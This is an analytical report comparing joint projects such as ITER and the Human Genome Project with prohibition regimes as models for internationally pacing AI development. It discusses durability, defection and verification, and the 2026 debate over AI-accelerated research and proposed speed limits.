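# Joint construction projects and prohibition regimes as models for pacing AI

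## What the two models are and how to compare them

Pacing AI means deliberately controlling how fast its capabilities advance, through anything from a short delay to a full halt. Governments could base it on either of two kinds of international institution. In joint construction projects, such as the ITER fusion reactor, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station, states build something difficult together. In prohibition regimes, states agree not to build, hold or sell something, as they did with biological weapons and, more loosely, with missiles. For AI, states would either build the most capable systems together or agree not to build them, or not to build them yet.

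*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven types. Two of these, "international joint research" and "enforcement of standards or restrictions", correspond roughly to the two models here. Others include scientific panels like the one on climate change and bodies that distribute benefits. The review also cautions that historical analogies to organisations founded decades ago may understate how much world politics has changed since. States now tend to extend existing bodies and norms before they create new ones, and US policy has shifted from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

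### Joint projects, prohibition regimes and exclusivity

In a joint project, several states or institutions share the cost, work and results of building one thing. A prohibition regime is a treaty or other arrangement whose members agree not to develop, hold or export something. Which of these activities it bans matters a good deal. An export ban leaves every member free to own the thing, while a development ban covers laboratory work, which outsiders have trouble observing. A speed limit on AI is also a prohibition, because a developer under one promises not to train or use a system until a date has passed or a test has found no problems.

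A joint project does not by itself prohibit any AI development. Its members can run their own programmes alongside it, and non-members have made no commitments. It may still slow the field a little by drawing scientists and computing power away from other projects.

Suppose a joint project starts with a six-month lead over an outside rival, measured in months of progress at the frontier's current pace. If the rival moves at that pace and the project moves at half of it because its members must agree on everything, the project loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up after a year. More generally, a project with a lead of L months that moves at a fraction f of the rival's speed keeps its lead for L/(1 − f) months. After that, the rival sets the pace for everyone, and the project's caution applies only to its own work.

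Some designers propose exclusivity as a remedy, meaning that only the joint project may do the work and all rival efforts are banned. This puts a prohibition regime inside the joint project. Someone has to find rival efforts, distinguish forbidden work from permitted research, and stop the forbidden work. That takes the same verification (the means by which members check that others comply) and enforcement as a plain ban. *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility of such hybrids and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for its misuse. So the first thing to ask about any joint AI project is whether it includes a ban.

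### Durability, speed and defection

Three measures make the historical cases comparable, though none of them is as simple as it sounds.

Durability is how long an arrangement keeps its members and does its job. An agreement can stay in force for much longer than it does its job, or for much less time. A weapons ban can remain in force for decades while a member runs a large secret weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty can also lapse while its former members, for their own reasons, keep behaving as it required. A prohibition regime does its job as long as the banned activity stays stopped, and a joint project does so as long as its members pay, work and produce what they set out to produce.

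Comparing the two models by how many years their arrangements lasted is also unfair to projects, which are supposed to end. The Human Genome Project, for example, closed because it had finished. Most bans are meant to be permanent, so the end of a ban usually counts as a failure. If an arrangement is still running, its age is only a minimum for its lifespan.

Measuring speed requires two intervals. The first runs from the proposal to the founding, when the agreement takes effect. The second runs from the founding to the result, which for a project is a working machine or a finished sequence, and for a ban is the day its members have actually given up what it prohibits. If there was an original plan, each interval is then divided by its planned length, so a project that was planned to take ten years and took twenty has a ratio of two. The ratio depends on how honest the plan was as well as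 how fast the work went, because founders who need money from parliaments have good reason to promise early dates.

For pacing AI, a slow founding is bad under either model, because the race continues during negotiations. Slow results may be a fault in a reactor project but the entire purpose of an AI project, provided that nobody outside it is going faster.

Defection covers three different events, and each needs its own denominator.

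| Kind of defection | What happens | Count it against |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A member openly leaves under the exit rules | All members that ever joined |
| Secret violation | A member stays in and breaks the rules | Members with the means to break them |
| Outside entry | A non-member, or a member acting separately, mounts a rival effort that the arrangement does not stop | All states, companies or institutions able to mount one |

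A treaty's violation rate can vary greatly depending on which members are counted. If a treaty has 180 members, of which ten could build the forbidden weapon and one does, the violation rate is about half a percent across all members. Among the ten that gave something up by joining, it is ten percent. The second figure is the useful one for AI, because a small number of American and Chinese companies lead and most governments could sign a ban without changing anything they do.

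### Why raw defection rates mislead

Even with the right denominators, nobody should line up the rates for projects and bans and pick the lower one.

Secret violations are undercounted because only the discovered ones are recorded. If inspectors, spies and defectors expose one violation in four, a single known case suggests about four real ones, but for most regimes nobody knows whether the chance of exposure is one in four or one in forty. Better verification also raises the number of known violations, so a well-inspected treaty can appear to be violated more often than one that nobody inspects. Withdrawals don't have this problem, because a state that leaves has to announce it.

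The five arrangements are famous, and people who write about AI cite them because each seems to offer a lesson, so they are not a representative sample. *International AI Institutions* lists thirty-five commonly invoked examples across its seven models and adds twenty-four neglected ones, but even that longer list leaves out most of the proposals that failed before anyone founded an institution. Five cases can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how likely it is.

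The most serious problem with the comparison is that the incentives differ. A state that leaves a joint project usually loses what it paid for, such as access to the machine, the data, and contracts for its own firms. But a state may gain by breaking a ban, and it gains most when everyone else complies, because it then has a weapon that nobody else has. A low withdrawal rate among reactor partners is therefore very weak evidence that a ban on advanced AI would hold. It may also be weak evidence about a joint AI project. If one member came to believe that it could build a decisive system alone, it would lose more by staying than by leaving, and would be tempted to defect as it might from an arms treaty.

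### Why pacing is under debate in December 2026

The immediate cause is evidence that AI progress has sped up, largely because AI now helps to produce it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as the explanation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data.

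The factor of two is an uncertain estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is also tentative. If the factor of two is right and the rate holds, AI would advance as much during three years of treaty negotiation as it would have in six years at the old pace.

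The assessment is also an early trial of verification, with mixed results. Anthropic showed METR a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

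Five days after METR published, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than trade its automated ones for the world's best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had given even odds of that happening before 2029. METR's estimate was the largest reason for the change, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent evidence.

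Calls for pacing began before either appeared. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that now has 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. They made the standard argument for arms agreements, that each company and each country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

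Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and later proposed a three-step plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company, then adds common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. By "pacing," Amodei does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety work. If he is right, a pacing agreement would not need to last nearly as long as a weapons ban.

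Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out at the end of November and proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the legal wait before a new frontier model can help build the next would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a voluntary wait of 14 days, plus a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to the September plan on the grounds that the company winning the race should not set its speed. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable,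 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Britain has been the most active government in seeking a general agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain would pursue this agreement, a "Manchester Compact", through its 2027 presidency of the G20. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These rules for developers fall well short of the verifiable global pause that other campaigners called for in December, and they include no joint project. The compact's prospects depend heavily on Washington. Burnham first took the idea of global AI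 standards to the United Nations in September. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

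## ITER: a fusion reactor built by seven members

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a gas so hot that light atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. Its builders aim to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. ITER will not generate electricity. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Europe, as host, pays 45.46% of the construction costs and the other members pay 9.09% each, according to the European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025).

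### Schedules and costs

ITER began as a Cold War gesture. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met, in Geneva in November 1985, their joint statement called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion, the last item on a long list (ITER, 2025). An earlier, looser collaboration called INTOR had grown out of a 1973 agreement between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Its national teams met in Vienna two to four times a year, but they had no organisation that could build a reactor and never got as far as a proper design.

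ITER's partners worked on designs from 1987 to 2001, then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to put the machine. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it entered into force on 24 October 2007. The founding came 22 years after the proposal, though the partners spent much of that time on engineering rather than diplomacy.

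When the members signed the agreement, they expected to start the reactor in 2016, after ten years of construction costing €5 billion, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The later dates in this table come mostly from the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

| Year of the plan | First operation | First deuterium-tritium experiments |
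|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2011 and 2012 | 2019, then 2020 | – |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

ITER's latest schedule moves the start of operation back nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but it delays the experiments that matter by only three or four. Under the 2016 plan, the "first plasma" of 2025 would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, at less than one percent of its full current, and engineers would then have spent years installing the rest. Under the new plan, most of those parts will be in place by the 2034 start. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) puts the delay to full magnetic energy at about three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the delay to deuterium-tritium operation at about four.

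ITER's record is poor, though, when measured from its founding. The founders allowed nine years, from 2007 to 2016, for a working reactor. Under the current plan, it will take 27 years, three times as long.

The cost estimates have grown too, but it's much harder to say by how much. The €5 billion figure dates from 2001, when the partners revised the design and halved its price. By 2010 the estimate was around €15 billion. The 2024 schedule added another €5 billion, but the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, would not give a new total because the way members pay for the project is so complicated. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) cites figures from the EU's auditors that now put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Yet Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* gives about €19 billion for the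 whole project.

Those two numbers can't have been calculated on the same basis. If €25.8 billion were 45.46% of the total, the total would be about €57 billion. That estimate is too crude to rely on, because Europe also provides the site and will pay a different share, 34%, once the reactor is running. But the range from 19 to 57 billion gives some idea of how confused the cost figures are.

Most of it comes from payment in kind. NEI Magazine explains that members contribute mostly finished parts and little money. Documents attached to the treaty give each contribution an estimated value, which is used to judge whether every member is doing its share. What a member actually spends on a magnet is separate from that estimate, and because each member spends in its own currency, at its own wages and through its own agency, nobody can simply add up the invoices. Press reports also confuse Europe's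 share with the total cost. For instance, Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) says construction costs have risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, since 2010. That implies a starting point of a little over €6 billion, which makes sense for Europe's share but not for the whole project, which already had a €15 billion estimate.

### Where the delay comes from

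Payment in kind also slows construction. Each member has a domestic agency that orders parts, usually from the member's own industry, and ships them to France. For example, the divertor is the component at the bottom of the vessel that absorbs the most intense heat. Japan makes its outer targets, Europe makes its inner targets and the bodies that hold them, and Russia makes its domes. These parts all go to China, where a consortium puts them together into 54 assemblies and ships them to France. The director-general is responsible for the quality of every part, but agencies he doesn't run hold most of the contracts.

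The members also shared the work of making the magnets. Six of the seven took part, over about 17 years, according to Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped coils and Japan made nine, using different supply chains, and the United States built the central magnet.

Dividing a machine like this among members is a slow way to build it, but they accept it because their own firms get the work and learn how to build reactor parts. One step may have been faster than it would have been for a country working alone, which was making the niobium-tin strand that the biggest magnets need. ITER needed several hundred tonnes of it, and the whole world had previously produced about 15 tonnes a year. Nine suppliers in six members raised output to 100 tonnes a year at the peak.

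The ITER Council, on which all seven members sit, must agree unanimously to appoint a director-general, change the management structure, set the total budget, alter the cost shares or admit a new member. On most other matters it tries to reach consensus and can fall back on votes weighted by contribution. Transferring responsibility for making a part from one member to another also requires the consent of those concerned. Such transfers can work. In 2016 South Korea took over two of the reactor vessel's nine sectors from Europe, which had been due to make them, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

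The 2024 schedule illustrates how slowly seven governments commit money. Barabaschi submitted it in June of that year. In 2025 he reported that the Council had signalled overall approval of the dates but had approved the costs only up to the end of 2028, and that the approval of costs was still subject to agreement by the members' governments. Work continued in the meantime, so the slow approval caused uncertainty more than lost months.

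A single country building ITER would have run into many problems too. The reactor is nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamak, and many of its parts had never been made before. Inspectors found that the edges of some vessel sectors were the wrong shape to weld together, and corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes on the thermal shields. Repairs to both took years. France's nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding, and the pandemic closed factories. ITER's management also admits that some of its planning was too optimistic, which is common in national megaprojects.

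The two lists overlap, however. During the pandemic, ITER had shipping backlogs and trouble getting inspectors to factories, and both problems are worse when the factories are on three continents. Any manufacturer can produce badly shaped edges, but the risk is greater when firms in South Korea and Europe are making neighbouring pieces of one ring. The European Commission attributes the delays and overruns partly to how new the machine is and partly to how complex the collaboration is. That seems right, but any estimate of how many years of delay each caused would be a guess.

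Recent progress complicates the case against collaboration. Crews lowered the first of the reactor core's nine modules into the pit in April 2025 and the sixth in July 2026. On 25 and 26 November 2026, they fitted the seventh, a 1,400-tonne load, between two modules already in place, with about five centimetres to spare on each side. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026) that assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and that ITER expects to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027. Welders will then join all nine into a closed ring.

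The project achieved this under the same treaty, with the same members, voting rules and division of parts as when it was falling behind schedule year after year. Barabaschi credits a reorganisation, adjusted contracts, repaired parts and a better relationship with the regulator. In June 2026 the Council also welcomed the regulator's decision to exempt the vessel from a set of pressure-equipment rules, which saves time and money, according to ITER (2026).

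Being early now does not show that the structure never mattered. It is easier to be early under a plan that has just pushed first operation back by nine years. The work has also changed, because all the large components of the core have arrived in France and one organisation now does most of the critical work itself, on one site. The divertor, which passes through four members' factories, is still to come.

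### Who can leave, and who has

The exit terms are strict. Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, no member could leave during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017. Euratom, as host, can't withdraw. Any other member may now give notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year, but it still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves after the reactor starts operating, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling it. By comparison, a state can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice without owing anything.

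These terms remove most of the reason to withdraw. A government that leaves ITER halfway through construction must still pay its full share of the construction costs and saves only its share of the later operating costs.

The American case suggests that the exit terms matter. The United States withdrew in 1998, when the price was €10 billion, and rejoined in 2003 after the partners had halved it. There was no treaty yet, so leaving had few consequences. By 2010 the estimate had reached about €15 billion, 50% more than the price that had led the United States to withdraw, but it stayed. It could not legally leave until 2017. One country's behaviour at two dates is weak evidence, and much else had changed, including the president, but it is what one would expect if the exit terms were working.

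It is less clear whether anyone could enforce the debt. Members settle disputes by consultation, mediation or "other procedures to be agreed, such as arbitration", so a government that refused to pay could also refuse arbitration. It could also stay a member and pay late, or pay less. Barabaschi's predecessor, Bernard Bigot, once told Science|Business that fusion was finally in sight so long as President Trump did not scale back American involvement. According to Science|Business, the EU's auditors warn that Euratom, the host, may be unable to sustain its larger contributions.

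None of the seven members has withdrawn since 2007, although six of them have been free to leave for the last nine years.

Britain and Switzerland have both stopped taking part in ITER at some point, but neither was a member in its own right; they took part through Euratom. Britain left Euratom when it left the EU, and has decided not to rejoin its research programme because it had missed out on too many construction contracts. It could still arrange a partial role in ITER, but the founding members, including Russia, would have to agree. Switzerland took part from 2014 to 2020, dropped out, and came back on 1 January 2026 under a wider research agreement with the EU. Because a member that is itself a bloc can shrink, the project lost the work of two capable countries for several years without any breach of its rules.

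Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has been the hardest test of the ITER arrangement. The particle physics laboratory CERN suspended Russia's observer status and other European projects cut their ties, but Russia remains a member of ITER and keeps its 9.1% share. *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project 'not an easy subject'* (Science|Business, 2022) reports that Jan Panek, a senior Commission official, told the European Parliament that the agreement contains no provision for excluding a signatory. He thought some form of sanction was technically possible, but the members would have had to agree on it, and China and India had not condemned the invasion. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, has since confirmed that a member can leave only by its own choice.

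Even if the other members had wanted to expel Russia, doing so would have been expensive, because Russia was building one of the six giant ring-shaped magnets that circle the vessel and a third of the gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. A Russian scientist at the ITER centre said of the magnet, "Without (the Russian coil), the tokamak will not work" (Euronews, 2022). The magnet was due to ship in May 2022, but sanctions kept Russian ships out of European ports, and it did not leave until the autumn. The delay probably did little harm, since repairs held up assembly of the core until 2024 anyway.

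The partners have even increased the dependence. The 2024 plan calls for many more gyrotrons, and ITER is buying up to 48 of them from Japan and Russia. In June 2026 it signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, and in July Russia's science minister toured the site, according to ITER (2026).

Payment in kind divided the machine among seven industries, which made it slow to build. It also makes members very hard to lose, because each one holds pieces that the others can't quickly replace. A project that bought its parts on the open market with pooled cash would probably have gone faster, but it would have had much less reason to keep Russia as a member.

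The agreement may face a harder test of durability later. It runs for 35 years, to 2042, and the Council can extend it by at most ten, to 2052. But the new schedule moves the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059. Unless the dates change again, the members will have to amend the treaty, and every one of them must ratify an amendment. Each would therefore have a veto over the reactor's final years. Even Euratom, which is not allowed to withdraw, could let the agreement lapse by refusing to ratify.

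### Rival machines

The ITER agreement has no exclusivity clause, so members can still build their own reactors. Article 20 limits what members receive or produce through ITER to peaceful uses, but leaves them free to use technology they develop independently for their own purposes. The director-general's duties include promoting collaboration among the members' domestic fusion programmes. Members also share the project's intellectual property on equal terms, so a government can use what it learns from the project at home.

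ITER's members are pursuing their own fusion programmes. According to ITER, the head of Russia's ITER agency, Anatoly Krasilnikov, says that his country is advancing its national programme on the basis of ITER. France's research minister announced a ten-year fusion strategy during a visit to the ITER site in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026). On 2 December the European Commission followed with a plan to prepare the rules, finance and industry that companies need to build the EU's first commercial fusion plants. It aims to have these ready by 2034, the year ITER should begin its first experiments.

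The machines most likely to overtake ITER are in the United States and China. SPARC, in Massachusetts, belongs to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that MIT researchers founded in 2018. SPARC uses newer superconductors that produce stronger magnetic fields, which allow a far smaller tokamak. China is building BEST, a compact tokamak in Hefei that will also burn deuterium and tritium. In late 2025, Commonwealth was aiming to start SPARC in 2027, and China planned to complete BEST by the end of 2027. Fusion projects run late, as ITER has, but each of these machines could be delayed by a decade and still be finished before ITER's deuterium-tritium experiments, scheduled for 2039.

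Private investment in fusion has gone mainly to American companies. The European Commission's evaluation puts private investment in EU fusion companies at €567 million up to 2025, or 5% of the world total, compared with 60% for the United States. These figures imply that the world total was about €11 billion and that American companies received nearly €7 billion, which is less than half of Europe's bill for ITER.

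Formally, this is outside entry rather than defection, and outside entry harms an arrangement only if it defeats the arrangement's purpose. ITER's purpose is to demonstrate that fusion is feasible, and an earlier success elsewhere would help with that.

There are good reasons to call it a division of labour. ITER passes knowledge to private fusion companies as a matter of policy, and experiments on tokamaks in China, South Korea, Europe and the United States have helped it design the system that protects its vessel from sudden losses of plasma control. The machines also have different jobs. SPARC should hold its plasma for about ten seconds, while ITER should run for 400 seconds at a much larger size, closer to what a power station would need. Sibylle Günter, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, said in 2024 that she knew of no other project that would examine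 the challenges as comprehensively in the foreseeable future. She is hardly neutral, since she works in publicly funded fusion research, but the two machines do differ in scale.

The tone is becoming more competitive, though. On a visit to ITER in September 2026, Jørgensen said he wanted the EU to be "the first in the world to commercialize fusion", according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. The EU's main competitors are its partners in ITER. If SPARC or BEST works well, some member's finance ministry will ask why it should keep paying for ITER's larger, older design.

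So far the members have kept paying and delivering. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe finished its last sector of the vessel in October 2026. All seven members had restated their commitment in June. As long as that continues, division of labour is the better description. But ITER has not restricted its members' own fusion work, and it would probably have lost members if it had tried. China, Russia and the United States would have had to give up their national programmes in 2006 for a share in a machine that will first burn its intended fuel 33 years later.

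## The Human Genome Project and its private rival

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters known as bases. Its scientists also mapped landmarks along the chromosomes, sequenced simpler organisms such as yeast and the fruit fly, and developed faster sequencing methods. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, in *The Human Genome Project*, trace the idea to a meeting in 1985, when many biologists thought it crazy or at best premature. The three men managed the project for its main funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending about $200 million a year for 15 years. Congress therefore expected a finished sequence by the end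 of 2005, for about $3 billion.

ITER's partners took 22 years to get from a proposal to a treaty in force. The Human Genome Project began five years after ITER was proposed and never had a treaty. Laboratories made their arrangements directly with one another, and Collins and colleagues doubt that the project would have gone so smoothly if heads of state and health ministers had organised it. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China eventually took part. No central body controlled the money, but NIH and Wellcome paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). The other centres therefore more or less had to follow any rule those two agreed on.

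### Why a genome is easier to share out than a reactor

A genome divides into regions that laboratories can work on separately. *On the sequencing of the human genome*, by Waterston, Lander and Sulston, describes the public project's method. Scientists first cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 bases and mapped where each belonged. A laboratory then broke its piece into short random fragments, read them by machine, and used a computer to reassemble them by matching the overlaps. If one laboratory did its piece badly, someone had to redo it, but the other laboratories could carry on. By contrast, a badly shaped sector of ITER's vessel may not fit its neighbours.

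The output was also data, which costs almost nothing to copy or send. Centres checked randomly chosen files from each other, and NIH could phase out a weak centre and give more work to an efficient one. Managers also made plans to reassign unfinished regions, but never had to use those plans.

As a result, no participant was indispensable, and the project had none of ITER's hold over its members, though it didn't seem to need it. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* lists five countries at a planning meeting in 1996, and all five were still taking part in 2003, along with China, which had joined since.

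### Celera's entry and the public reply

On 9 May 1998, Craig Venter, a prominent geneticist, and Perkin-Elmer, a manufacturer of sequencing machines, announced a company that would "substantially complete" the human sequence in three years, at a tenth of the federal project's cost. They named it Celera Genomics. The public project was halfway through its schedule and the US government had spent about $1.9 billion on it, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998), the record of a hearing held five weeks after the announcement. One question before Congress was whether to scale back the public project.

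Venter planned to skip the mapping stage, which would avoid a good deal of preparation. In his method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, a laboratory breaks up the entire genome at once, reads millions of random fragments and uses a computer to assemble them. But human DNA contains many nearly identical repeated stretches, so the computer may join pieces that belong far apart. The public project's scientists had debated the method in 1996 and 1997 and rejected it, mainly because they expected it to make a finished sequence much more expensive.

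Comparing the two projects' budgets overstates Celera's cost advantage. Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* put the company's budget at $300 million, but the public project's $3 billion also paid for maps, new technology, and research on other organisms and ethics. Human sequencing was a small fraction of the total, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding*. Celera also planned to use several resources that public money had already paid for.

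Wellcome responded within days by adding money. The Financial Times' *Wellcome Trust puts $184m into gene race* (1998) reported the increase on 13 May, and the Sanger Centre, Wellcome's laboratory near Cambridge, raised the share of the genome it would sequence from one-sixth to one-third. The American agencies issued a new plan in the autumn, and the whole consortium revised it again the next spring.

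| Date | Target for a draft | Target for the finished sequence | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | End of 2005 | About $3 billion over 15 years |
| May 1998 | None | End of 2005 | $184 million more from Wellcome over seven years |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 | – |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest | $81.6 million in new NIH grants; about $77 million from Wellcome for 12 months |
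| Outcome | June 2000 | April 2003 | – |

The March 1999 figures come from *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that led the American side. Wellcome's $77 million may overlap with the $184 million it had already promised, so the two shouldn't be added together.

The March 1999 target was a gamble because it required the centres to raise production about tenfold within months, and earlier attempts to more than double or triple production in a year had nearly always failed. Collins, who directed NHGRI, had proposed the target at a February meeting in Houston, when the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. The five largest centres had recently competed for the same grants, but by then they were holding weekly conference calls and sharing their methods. By March 2000 the consortium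 had put two billion of the three billion bases into the public database, according to the Human Genome Project's *Human Genome Sequence 2/3 Complete* (2000).

Celera began sequencing human DNA in September 1999 and announced on 6 April 2000 that it had finished reading one person's genome, though it still had to assemble the fragments (BioCentury, *Celera crosses finish line*, 2000).

Several attempts to merge the two efforts failed. Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's programme, then held a series of meetings at his home and got both sides to agree to a joint announcement, according to Human Genome News' *Human Genome Project Milestones Celebrated at White House* (2000). As agreed, Venter and Collins appeared together with President Clinton on 26 June 2000. The two groups published their drafts in the same week of February 2001.

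Celera stopped sequencing the genome at that point. The public centres spent another two years filling gaps and correcting errors, and declared the project complete in April 2003. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) puts the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with the $3 billion Congress had expected. Unadjusted for inflation, American spending from 1990 to 2003 was about $3.7 billion. By the measure used for ITER, the project took about 0.85 times as long as planned, while ITER is on course to take three times as long as planned to reach first operation.

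That ratio depends on what "complete" means. The draft of June 2000 covered about 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome and had some 150,000 gaps. The 2003 version covered 99% of that part, with fewer than 400 gaps, but left out about 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read reliably. Another consortium did not fill these in until March 2022, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. By the strictest standard, the job took 32 years, about twice as long as planned. The looser standard seems fairer, since the project's stated target was 95% of the gene-containing part, which the 2003 version exceeded.

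### The Bermuda Principles

The public project's rules on data made Celera's task easier. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda, at Wellcome's invitation, and agreed to put new stretches of human sequence online within 24 hours. Until then, American policy had allowed laboratories six months to release their data. Under the new rule nobody would get early access, including the laboratory that produced the sequence. The participants also pledged not to seek patents.

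According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the daily release of data grew out of research on a nematode worm, where scientists shared unpublished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston brought the habit when they moved from the worm to the human genome. Some participants feared that their governments would object, and Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned policies that conflicted with the principles. All three had to make exceptions to stay in the project. American laboratories also expected that hoarding data would count against them in their next grant review.

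The principles bound only the project's own members, so data flowed mostly from the public project to Celera. Celera's scientists could download the public sequence every day. In 1998 Venter had promised to release Celera's data every three months. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes his reply when told that this fell short of the Bermuda standard: "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". But Celera released most of its data only with its 2001 draft, and anyone who wanted to see it had to agree not to redistribute it. The public centres therefore could not merge it into a database that anyone could copy freely.

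Celera acknowledged that it had used public data to save time and about $60 million, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. That is a fifth of its announced budget. A bitter technical argument followed over how much the data contributed to Celera's result. Celera had read each base about five times on average. It then cut the public sequence into 550-base fragments and fed them into its computers along with its own data.

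Waterston and his co-authors, all leaders of the public project, argued that Celera's use of fragments cut from the public sequence preserved the public assembly. The fragments overlapped perfectly, so a computer could rejoin them. They tested this on chromosome 22. From perfectly overlapping fragments that covered each base only twice, the software rebuilt half of the chromosome in continuous stretches of at least 421,000 bases. From random fragments at about the depth of Celera's own data, the corresponding figure was 11,000. The team concluded that Celera had not produced an independent sequence.

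Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that chromosome 22 is only about 1% of the genome and that its finished sequence was far cleaner than most of the public data. When they used all the public data and allowed for realistic errors, the figure for chromosome 22 fell from about 2.5 million bases to about 20,000. They said the long-range order came from their own fragments, which they had read from both ends. Half of Celera's sequence lay in linked stretches of over 3.5 million bases, compared with under 0.3 million in the public draft.

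Both sides were defending their own work, and both seem to have been partly right. Celera's data clearly improved the ordering. But its 2001 paper included no assembly made from Celera's data alone, and Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of the paper's two assemblies used the method in a completely pure form. Congress had wondered in 1998 whether Celera made the public project redundant, but in 2001 Celera was still relying on that project's output.

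Like the Human Genome Project, a joint AI project that published its methods or trained models as it went along could have little or no lead, because its rivals would start each day from its latest results. The genome scientists accepted this because they wanted everyone to have the sequence. An AI project set up to control the pace of development would have to keep secrets, and so would lose some of the easy checking and coordination that the genome centres got from openness.

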